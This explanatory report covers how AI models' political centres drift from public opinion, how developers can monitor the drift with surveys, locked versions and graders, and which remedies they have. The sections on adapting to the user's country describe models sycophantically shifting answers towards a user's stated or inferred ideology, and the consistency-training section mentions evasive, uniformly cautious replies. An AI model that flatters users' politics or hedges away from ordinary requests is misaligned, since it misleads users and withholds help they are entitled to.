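1. The AI's edits alone pull posts back by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.
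2. As people react to one another's edited posts, the total pull grows to 0.07 × 0.2 / 0.37, or about 0.04.
3. Polls therefore settle at about 0.56 instead of 0.60.
4. If the developer resets *ν* to 0.56, the polls rise to about 0.59, and further updates bring them closer to 0.60.

In this example, following the public corrects most of the distortion, while a model that never moves permanently holds opinion back. But the correction depends on people keeping some attachment to their original opinions. As that attachment, *λ*, approaches zero, the public's average moves towards *ν* wherever the developer sets it, and a poll then mostly measures the model's influence.

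In simulations based on a real Twitter network, with editing patterns estimated from Gemma 3, the eventual shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the direct effect of the model's edits. This ratio is not typical, and it assumes that users let the tool edit every post on the topic.

### When model text becomes training data

Models can also influence their successors directly, because people publish model-written text and developers collect it for training. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, simulated this with tweets by US senators. They trained a small model on the tweets, had it write new ones, and added these to a pool with more human tweets. They then trained a fresh model on a sample from the pool and repeated the process for 20 generations. They tested five mixtures of human tweets, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and used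 a larger Llama model to judge the political lean of the results.

Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones on both sides rarer. The effect on the average depended on the human tweets:

| Lean of the human tweets | Effect of repeated training |
|---|---|
| Strongly left or strongly right | The lean became weaker |
| Moderately left | The lean became stronger |
| Moderately right | The lean reversed |

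Repeated training would produce this pattern if it pulled text towards a single point somewhat left of the middle, regardless of where the senators stood. A developer who used such text to gauge current opinion would conclude that the public is calmer and less divided than it really is.

The simulation is much simpler than the real process. It used models with only one to two billion parameters, relied only on fine-tuning, and did not filter out bad text between generations. It also covered only American politics in English. The results show that the loop can change a model's political lean, but not which way the next commercial model will move.

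The loss of unusual views may be a more general risk than a shift to the left or right. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that models spread majority accounts of history more than minority ones because they predict frequent text. It also argues that this imbalance will probably grow as model output enters later training data. A minority view could then fade from the training data even if just as many people still hold it. A developer who wants a model to follow public opinion therefore needs evidence from people, such as surveys, as well as text from the web.

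## How can developers detect that a model's political centre is out of date?

Surveys can show where the public's centre is now, but a developer also needs to know why the neutrality gap has changed, and a single bias score doesn't separate the possible causes. The public's views may have moved (opinion shift), the developer may have altered the model (model change), or the test's questions and grader may no longer reflect current politics (test ageing).

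### A design that separates the causes

A monitoring programme can separate these causes by keeping some things fixed while others vary:

1. State the reference public and the reference date. "Adults in Canada, October 2026" is precise enough for someone else to check.
2. Write a fixed set of questions and put it to the current product in every wave of testing. If the replies change by more than they do between two runs on the same day, something about the product has probably changed.
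3. Write a second set for each wave, drawn from current disputes, and give each issue a current salience weight. The Environics Institute's question about the most important problem facing Canadians is one possible source of weights.
4. Put both sets to a locked version as well, meaning a dated copy of the model with the same instructions and settings every time and no web search. Its score on the fixed set should stay the same, so a change there points to a fault in the test.
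5. Survey the reference public in the same weeks, with questions that the model can answer on the same scale.

The developer can then make four comparisons.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| This wave's survey and the last one, same questions | Opinion shift |
| The current product and the locked version, same day | Model change |
| Old and new scores for the same archived replies | A change in the grader |
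| The gap on the fixed set and on the refreshed set, same model and month | The fixed set no longer matches current disputes |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the public, the product and the locked version are all at 0 in spring. By autumn the public has moved to +0.20 and the product to +0.08, while the locked version is still at 0. The product's gap from the public is now −0.12. The opinion shift alone would have produced a gap of −0.20, and the model change closed 0.08 of it. A developer who tracked only the product would see a move to the right and might reverse it, which would widen the gap.

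If the product's gap on the refreshed set is −0.17, the extra 0.05 comes from issues that the fixed set leaves out or weights wrongly. The formula that splits a change in the overall gap into opinion and salience components can then show how much of that difference comes from the weights.

Developers need to keep the fixed questions private. Otherwise the questions may end up in training data, and a model could learn balanced replies to them without becoming more balanced on anything else.

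### How many people to survey

Sampling error limits how small a shift a survey can detect. To detect a change of size *d* in a percentage near *p*, the number of people needed in each wave is about:

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.842)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.842 comes from 80 per cent power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change. For a 5-point change around 50 per cent, *n* = 2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / 0.0025 = 1,570.

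| Change to detect, around 50% | People per wave |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 4,360 |
| 2 points | 9,810 |

Two polls the size of Gallup's, with about 1,000 people each, can reliably detect a change of about 6 points. Samples of that size are more than large enough to detect the recent swings in American opinion on immigration, but far too small to detect the slow changes on same-sex marriage.

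These figures assume a simple random sample. Pollsters usually have to weight their samples to match the population, which makes the results less precise, so real surveys need more people.

Testing more issues also increases the sample needed. If a developer tests 20 issues at the 5 per cent level and opinion hasn't changed on any of them, an average of one issue per wave will falsely appear to have changed. Dividing the significance threshold by 20 prevents most false alarms, but it raises the sample needed to detect a 5-point change from about 1,570 people per wave to about 2,990. These figures are for one country, and even with the smaller sample, thirty countries would need 47,100 people per wave.

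### Keeping one version fixed

A locked version can change its answers just because the date in its prompt changes. Many open models come with a chat template, code that formats a conversation for the model, and some templates insert today's date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six such models on general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming, changing only the date to different days between 2024 and 2026. Between two dates, a median of 6.6 per cent of the items switched between correct and incorrect. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 per cent.

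The total scores moved by only about 2 points because most of the switches cancelled out. A bias score could hide the same kind of instability. The models produced identical text each time when the date and everything else were fixed, but none of the 11 widely used evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default.

None of their tests were political. Political questions may be more sensitive to the date, since the right answer can depend on it. It makes sense to fix the date for the locked version and use the real date for the current product, because users get the real date.

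A locked version is also hard to keep. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, looked up the retirement dates of the 50 models that biomedical papers name most often. The median time from a paper's publication to the model's retirement was 538 days. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it.

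Developers can keep running their own retired models internally, but outsiders usually can't. An outside monitor can use an open-weight model as the control, or run the old and new locked versions side by side for at least one wave before the developer retires the old one. The overlap shows how much of the next change in scores comes from switching versions.

Scores change too much between releases for developers to reuse an old version's score for a new one. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited three successive releases from each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), using the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, social bias and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8 points from one release to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected by chance. Nearly half the changes were for the worse. On the truthfulness test,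 Qwen's score rose from 42.5 to 51.3 per cent and then fell to 24.7.

The audit covered small models and no political tests, so the 8 points don't apply to a commercial chatbot's political score. But the audit does support reporting the exact model version and test date with every score, which is sensible and takes little effort.

Researchers often omit a model's exact version and the date they used it. Of 246 radiology studies that used language models, 27.6 per cent gave the exact version and 35.8 per cent gave the date of access, according to *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*. Zahran and colleagues checked 16 papers that used models whose template inserts the date, and none gave the date, though 13 named the graphics processor. Tests of political bias may be better reported, but readers can't tell from an undated bias score which public the model was supposed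 to suit.

### When the grader is out of date too

Most large tests use a language model as the grader, and the grader has its own training cutoff. If the grader takes *c*ᵍ to be the centre, it reports a gap of *m* − *c*ᵍ, while the true gap is *m* − *c*.

Suppose a model and its grader both still place the American centre on immigration where it was in Gallup's 2024 poll. In 2025 the grader would report a gap of zero, although the true gap was +0.35. A second grader with a similar training cutoff would probably give the same result, so agreement between graders, which Anthropic uses as a check, can't rule out this error.

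Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga measured a similar problem in *Opinions are Made to be Changed* (2021). They trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to decide whether tweets about gender equality and healthcare supported or opposed a cause. The tweets dated from 2014 to 2019. They trained each classifier on one year's tweets and tested it on tweets from that year and later years.

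On healthcare, the classifiers' average score was 0.664 out of 1 for tweets from the same year, 0.590 a year later and 0.542 after five years, a fall of 18 per cent. More than half of the loss came in the first year. On gender equality, the score fell 15 per cent over five years. Alkhalifa and colleagues also tried updating the classifiers' representations of words using recent, unlabelled tweets. The best method cut the falls to 7 and 5 per cent respectively, so vocabulary was part of the problem.

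Today's graders have learned far more about language than those classifiers had, so they may go out of date more slowly. Older graders don't always use the up-to-date reference material developers give them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told 13 models to mark answers against a supplied reference answer, then replaced some of the references with false ones. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at marking by the supplied reference fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent when the reference was false. The decline almost vanished when the replacement matched the grader's existing knowledge, which suggests that graders were relying on that knowledge instead of the reference.

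GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on any of the four question sets. On the science questions, the ordinary version of one Qwen3 model lost 49 points, while a version that reasons before answering lost 14. Newer graders may therefore handle a current reference much better, but Lee and colleagues tested plain facts, which are easier to match than political slant.

The opposite error is to trust the reference material too much. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to find answers that cited a replaced internet standard. The models received summaries of the old and new documents, and sometimes a record of which standards were still in force. For 24 of the outdated citations, the researchers removed the replacement from the record, so that it listed the old standard as current.

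| Grader | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When warned that the record was incomplete, the first three models caught most of what they had missed, but they also raised some false alarms. A developer who briefs a grader on current politics faces the same risk. If the briefing leaves out a new party or a new side in a dispute, the grader may pass replies that leave it out too.

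Graders may also overcorrect. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on 312 questions about German law. The models applied old rules after the law had changed, but they also preferred newer rules in cases that an older version of the law governed, especially when they used web search. A grader with search might mark down an accurate account of a 2022 debate because the debate has since changed.

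A developer can check a grader by having people score a sample of the same replies in every wave. Graders that compare each reply with one left-wing and one right-wing text, like the one in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, also need new texts when the parties' arguments change.

### Asking people which way the answers lean

Developers can avoid relying on an outdated grader by having people rate slant, because people judge answers against their current idea of the middle. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, put contentious questions to each model, ask a representative sample of Americans whether each answer is slanted and in which direction, and average the ratings.

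Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes results as of May 2025. More than 10,000 people rated answers from 24 models to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived this slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest.

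By late summer the order had changed. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that people in that run rated Grok as the most left-wing of the major models, and that all of them except Gemini leaned noticeably left. Grok's answers may have changed relative to OpenAI's, but the first results combined several models from each company, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable.

The ratings would be more useful for monitoring if each wave included some replies from earlier waves. Raters compare each reply with their own idea of the middle, so their ratings approximate the neutrality gap without a scale for *m* and *c*. If the rating of an old reply changes, the public's sense of the middle has probably moved, because the reply is the same. If ratings change for new replies but not for old ones, the model has changed.

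Perceived slant is an imperfect target because, as Hall told Harrison, people may consider a factually wrong answer neutral and a correct one biased. He would like companies to use ratings of perceived slant to adjust their models as political norms change, but considered large regular surveys too expensive for now. Instead, companies could survey small groups and train models to predict their ratings. In May 2025 he thought models could not yet do this accurately, and *AI's Political Architecture* reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's.

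### Can a model replace the survey?

If a model could estimate public opinion accurately, a developer would not need to survey 47,100 people in each wave. The developer could get an estimate either by having the model play many individual respondents and counting their answers, or by asking it directly what percentage of people would choose each option.

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared asking GPT-4o mini directly how a group would answer with having it simulate individual members of the group. They used 84 questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans, whom they split into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. Asking directly was more accurate in 77 per cent of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The simulated individuals agreed with one another far more than real people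 do.

Post-training may explain some of this. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 economic questions that Pew asked in 2019 to test three pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. The base models were better at playing respondents, and the post-trained ones were generally better at estimating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only as an estimator, did best. About 14 per cent of its predicted answers would have to move to a different option to match the real answers, compared with 27 per cent for a guess that divides people equally among the options.

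A third study, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026), covered 125 countries. Models predicted people's estimates of what share of their compatriots would give up 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by about 5 percentage points on average, about as accurate as an ordinary regression, and three other models were off by 7 to 15. But the researchers gave the models survey data on people's own willingness to pay, so this method would reduce the need for surveys but not remove it. The models also did worse in poorer countries and those with less internet access, where surveys are often scarce too.

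A single estimate that may be off by 5 to 15 points is too inaccurate to detect a 5-point shift. An error that stayed the same in every wave would cancel out when the developer compared two waves. But a locked model without new information will give roughly the same estimate in both waves, even if public opinion has changed. A newer model may give a different estimate because of changes in its training, even if opinion is the same.

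All three studies also used surveys from before the models' cutoffs, so none tested whether a model can detect a later shift. Grief-Albert and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a model reproduces the opinions of one period or a blend of several. For now, models are more useful for choosing which issues to survey than for replacing surveys.

### Different tests, different verdicts

The choice of test can change the result even when the model and the date stay the same. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used two tests from Swiss politics. One was Smartvote, a questionnaire that politicians complete before elections so that voters can compare their views. Barmettler compared 66 models' answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. In the other test, models read the government's short summaries of 48 federal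 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and voted yes or no on each. Barmettler compared these votes with the parties' recommendations.

Eight leading models completed both the Smartvote questionnaire and the referendums. On Smartvote, they agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones, with an average correlation of −0.77 between how far right a party was and how much a model agreed with it. On the referendums, the average correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed more with Die Mitte, a centrist party, than with any other party. The models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 points higher than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums.

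Barmettler attributes the difference between the Smartvote and referendum results to Smartvote asking abstract questions while referendums require concrete decisions. That may be part of the explanation, but some Smartvote questions are also concrete, such as one about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Smartvote also allows four answers and the referendums only two, which accounts for some of the size of the shift. Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral in 40, on left-wing and right-wing proposals alike, so their agreement with a party depends partly on how often that party recommends voting no.

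GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss majority's vote 98 per cent of the time, but this may not mean that its political leanings match those of Swiss voters. The prompts gave each referendum's title and date, and the model may have reproduced many of the results from its training data.

The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only eight models, but the difference is large enough to matter for monitoring. A developer who replaced a questionnaire with concrete cases between two waves of testing could report that a model had moved to the centre when it had not changed. Running both kinds of test in every wave would avoid this mistake.

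A dispute in the summer of 2026 was about a similar problem. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reported a Washington Post test that reused the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. The Post limited each answer to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 per cent. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides in 57 per cent.

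OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers Gemini had sometimes given. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context.

The 30-word limit greatly affects the results. One critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and got results similar to the Post's. Without the limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 62 per cent, and without any of the Post's formatting instructions it was 34 per cent. But the same critic found that about two thirds of the model's answers to the more evenly contested questions still leaned at least slightly left overall, so the lower figures don't show that the model is unbiased.

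Another objection concerns what counts as the other side. One question is whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini was the only model to argue for conquest, but many American conservatives would reject that argument too, so leaving it out is weak evidence of a left-wing slant. Test ageing causes a related problem with trade. A reply sceptical of tariffs would have matched the usual Republican position in 2012, but a grader in 2026 might class it as left-leaning.

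Schaul checked that the results were consistent. The Post asked each question five times, and a model that classified the answers agreed with the reporter in 98 per cent of cases. The test therefore seems to measure reliably which arguments a model keeps when it has room for only one or two, but it is much weaker evidence about the answers people get in ordinary conversations.

### What developers are known to run

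Anthropic and OpenAI have each published results from a reusable set of political prompts, which covers the second step of the design. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Post that the company tests extensively for bias before every model launch. OpenAI has compared older and newer models on the same prompts and estimated how often bias appears in real ChatGPT traffic. Outside researchers have repeated the same questions more often, every week or even every day.

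Neither company's published test uses a regularly updated set of questions weighted by salience. Neither company reports surveying the public at the same time, or retesting a locked model version long after release. They may do some of this privately. Judging by what they have published, they can detect that a new model answers differently from an old one, but not that public opinion has moved away from both.

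The cheapest thing developers could add is an archive of dated replies from the products people use. A company can pay people to rate old replies years later, but it can't recreate a chat product after the system prompt, search results and underlying model have all changed.

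## How can developers correct an outdated or misplaced centre?

A developer who finds that a model is off centre can change the text in its prompt, retrain it, or tell users which public and date it is balanced for. Some of these remedies update the model's facts without changing its political position.

| Remedy | Does it update facts? | Does it move the political centre? |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | A few at a time | It can make the tone more even |
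| Live search | Yes | Yes, towards whatever the retrieved pages favour |
| Adapting to the user's country | No | In principle |
| Fine-tuning towards a year | Yes, up to the training cutoff | Unknown |
| Consistency training | No | Yes, towards the middle of two chosen texts |
| New example answers and raters | Some | Yes |
| Disclosure | No | No |

Researchers have tested most of these seven remedies with factual questions or fixed sets of political prompts. None of these studies measured a shift in public opinion and then checked whether a remedy closed the resulting gap, so it's unknown how well any of the remedies would work against a real shift.

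### Rewriting the system prompt

Developers can change a system prompt without retraining the model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the prompt the company introduced in its apps on September 1, 2026. The prompt includes the current date and gives Claude's knowledge cutoff as the end of June. Claude should answer as a highly informed person from June would if talking to someone today, warn that its information about office-holders may be outdated, and suggest a web search.

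In its prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to argue for a political position as its defenders would, and to finish with opposing views even if Claude agrees with it. Claude should also be cautious about giving opinions on "currently contested political topics". That phrase implies a reference date, but the prompt doesn't name a country or public whose disputes count. Claude also has to judge what is contested in December from knowledge that ends in June. If a dispute began between those months, Claude could treat the question as settled unless it searched first.

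A prompt can also supply a single missing fact. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these prompts, quotes a notice that Anthropic wrote for Claude Opus 5. According to the notice, the company suspended two models on June 12 because of US export controls and restored access on July 1. Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm these events, which came after its cutoff, and to describe the controls fairly without giving an opinion. A developer could add an election result in the same way. But each notice makes the prompt longer in every conversation, so this method can't cover thousands of changes in laws and offices. Adding only the date may not help much. In Phan and Nguyen's test, most models kept using Vietnam's old provinces even when the system prompt contained the date.

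*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tested Anthropic's instructions on balance by giving Claude Opus 4.7 matched requests about left-wing and right-wing topics, with and without the instructions. With them, the score for even treatment in tone and framing rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but the helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4, so the average of the two barely changed. Part of this trade-off may come from the test, because the grader marks replies down for hedging, while Anthropic wants Claude to add opposing views to a one-sided essay.

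### Adding live search

Models with web search can find facts from after their training cutoff, but only if they search. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 per cent of a set of questions about the US midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 for 95 per cent. These questions asked for information that is obviously current, such as lists of candidates. An outdated centre is more likely to affect questions that seem timeless, such as whether immigration benefits a country, and Anthropic gives no search rate for those.

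Search also brings in the slant of the pages it finds. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that this can happen even when every page is accurate, because a model that follows its sources closely tends to reproduce their balance of views. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and De Souza (2026) gave models articles about COVID-19 treatments and found that the articles' ideological language carried over into the answers.

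A simple formula shows what this does to the neutrality gap. Let *m*₀ be the model's position without search, *s* the average position of the retrieved pages, and *r* how closely the model follows them, from 0 to 1:

*m* = (1 − *r*) × *m*₀ + *r* × *s*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is at 0, the public has moved to +0.20, and *r* is 0.5. If the retrieved pages match the public, the model moves to +0.10 and the gap shrinks from −0.20 to −0.10. If the pages average −0.10 instead, the model moves to −0.05 and the gap widens to −0.25, even though all its facts are now up to date.

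The direction of the slant depends on the country and the search system. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations from real conversations in spring 2025. About 9 per cent were to news outlets.

| Search models from | Left-leaning outlets | Centre | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 75.2% | 0.8% |
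| Perplexity | 23.6% | 72.8% | 1.2% |

Yang reports these percentages, though Google's add up to slightly more than 100. Right-leaning outlets are clearly scarce, but the labels are based on the links that registered American Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter. That is why Spain's *El País* and France's *Le Monde* both count as left-leaning.

In Iceland, the slant went the other way. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a question-answering service before the country's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. Of the 153 citations they could match to a national media survey, 57 per cent went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. But the cited outlets' audiences resembled the population on the divide between nationalists and internationalists, which matters more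 for a vote on Europe. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

Access to websites may explain part of such patterns. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models with search to recommend parties to invented voters during Japan's 2026 election. The models were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Communist Party when a voter opposed amending the constitution, although other left-wing parties also opposed it. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the party leaving its website and newspaper open to AI companies' crawlers, which major Japanese news outlets block. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Grok models cited national newspapers more than the other models did, yet showed the largest shifts towards the Communists.

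Search engines have slants too. Before the 2024 European elections, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, sent neutral queries to four search engines from five countries. The results mentioned the radical right more than the other political families. In the United States, 83 per cent of the issues in Google's results were ones that matter more to Republicans, or 62 per cent when the economy was excluded. Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot with web access, suggested a similar mix of American issues to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, though the study collected only 77 chatbot answers about the American election.

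Search can bring other governments' views into answers about foreign policy. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that four leading chatbots tested by Forum AI cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT and China's *Global Times*, in 35 per cent of their answers to foreign policy questions.

Asking a model to use better sources has only a weak effect. When Einarsson and colleagues listed trusted websites in the system prompt, the share of citations to those sites rose from 12 to 21 per cent. A developer can instead enforce a list in software. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) deliberately built slanted chatbots by restricting GPT-5.1's searches to outlets of one political leaning and adding a slanted prompt. The same kind of filter could enforce a balanced mix of outlets, but somebody would have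 to decide what counts as balanced in each country.

A vetted archive avoids unreliable pages but can go out of date. The Icelandic service also had several hundred expert articles about the EU, written between 2011 and 2013. Answers drawn from web search addressed the question in 91.5 per cent of reviews, compared with 48.5 per cent for answers drawn from the archive. The archive answers were worst on the positions people take in the debate, failing to address the question in 59 per cent of reviews. Most of these failures were responses stating that the information was missing, which is better than presenting the debate of 2013 as current.

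### Adapting to the user's country

If a user states a country, the model could present the range of views held there. This would address a misplaced centre, because one model could then use a different centre for each country. The model would still need current information about each country, or it would reflect that country's past politics.

A model may answer as if the user were American when no country is stated. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT political statements through its custom instructions and memory, then asked questions on unrelated topics. The researchers never mentioned a country, but the answers mostly reflected American views, and one recommended going to church. ChatGPT also adapted its answers to the politics it inferred from the statements.

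A feature meant to adapt to a country may also adapt to the user's opinions. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on disputes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. When a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative, the models' answers moved in that direction. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education.

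Even a user's vocabulary affected the answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same questions using terms associated with opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for three closed ones. Some of these terms carry different implications, so not every reversal is flattery. But someone who uses a party's vocabulary could receive answers closer to that party's position without stating a preference.

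Models may also adjust their answers to whoever they infer is asking, even when nobody has told them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compares this with interviewer effects in surveys, where people answer differently depending on who is asking. It argues that models score as left-leaning on standard questionnaires partly because they defer to a presumed questioner.

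Adaptation doesn't always spread from one topic to another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had users reveal their politics in conversations about abortion, then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on guns mirrored the user's identity. The difference from the ChatGPT experiment could come from newer models, or from ChatGPT's custom instructions, which exist to personalise its answers.

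A developer could check for the problem with four test users, one left-wing and one right-wing in each of two countries. The answer should differ between the countries by the distance between their publics' centres, which is 0.542 for Andorra and Albania in the old survey figures. Within a country, it should be the same for both users. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied the user's politics but not the user's stated country, so the most basic test of this remedy has not been done.

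### Fine-tuning towards a target year

Prompts and search leave the model itself unchanged, but fine-tuning can make it favour the newest information it already has. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) called this temporal alignment in *Set the Clock*. They collected 20,148 questions whose answers had changed several times between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, scored highest when they marked its answers against the facts of 2019.

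They tried three methods:

1. Add "as of" and a year to the question, with five example questions and answers from that year.
2. Fine-tune the model on answers that were correct in the target year, without mentioning the year.
3. Fine-tune it to use the latest answer it knows for each question, and to state which year that answer comes from.

For the second method, Zhao and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model to each possible training question and chose the 5,000 questions where its answers came closest to the correct one. They wanted to bring out knowledge the model already had, because training a model on facts it doesn't know can encourage it to make things up.

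Fine-tuning worked better than prompting and improved Llama 2's score on 2022 answers by up to 62 per cent. Fine-tuning the model towards 2010 raised its score for that year to 2.8 times the original. Van Adrichem and colleagues later also found that a small amount of fine-tuning can reset a model's apparent date.

These experiments concern facts, such as who held a title in a given year. A model that has learned to name the 2022 champion hasn't necessarily learned to present a political dispute as people saw it in 2022. Temporal alignment also can't give a model information from after its cutoff, so although it might close the gap between 2019 and 2022 in Llama 2, it can't account for changes between 2022 and the day someone uses the model. And if opinion swings back, as American opinion on immigration did after 2024, moving a model to its newest year can take it further from current opinion.

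### Consistency training

Consistency training targets uneven treatment instead of outdated knowledge. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* starts from 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. A model has to argue that each is good and that each is bad. A grader then applies two measures:

- Sentiment Consistency compares the two replies in a pair for slanted wording, selective caveats and similar techniques.
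- Helpfulness Consistency measures how directly and fully each reply does what the user asked.

A model that hedges on everything can score well on the first measure and badly on the second, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever it is asked to can do the opposite.

The second measure's name is misleading, because the grader scores each reply separately and averages the results. If a partly helpful reply counts as half, a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right scores 50 per cent, the same as one that partly helps both.

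The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 500 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a subtly left-wing text and a subtly right-wing one. Qwen3-14B answered questions about the topics, and a grader placed each reply on a scale between the two texts. The reward was the reply's balance score multiplied by its helpfulness score.

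| Reply | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Fully slanted and helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the numbers prevents a model from earning the top reward by avoiding the question. For a second set of about 500 prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

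After training, Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6 to 95.1. Three other graders also found large improvements. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which the researchers had not used for training, the model's score rose from 82 to 98 per cent.

The training also moved the model's policy preferences from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Kamala Harris is at −9.6 and Mitt Romney is at +9.5. The scale is based on an older Llama model's simulations of the politicians' preferences, so it may not match their current positions.

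The researchers also tested earlier releases. The table covers some of them, in order of release within each company.

| Model | Average | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.8% | 28.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 28.4% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 42.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 35.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.5% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
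| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.4% | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 40.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Grok 3 | 54.4% | 30.4% | 78.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5% | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Developers can't assume that the next release will fix the problem, because consistency has not improved steadily with newer models. OpenAI's average rose sharply with GPT-5, fell almost to GPT-4's level with GPT-5.2, and then partly recovered. Claude 3 Opus had the best Sentiment Consistency in the table and by far the worst helpfulness, a combination that uniform caution would produce. All of these models now have successors.

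The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness in Anthropic's own tests but 39.3 per cent for Sentiment Consistency. It can give both sides similar depth and still describe one more warmly.

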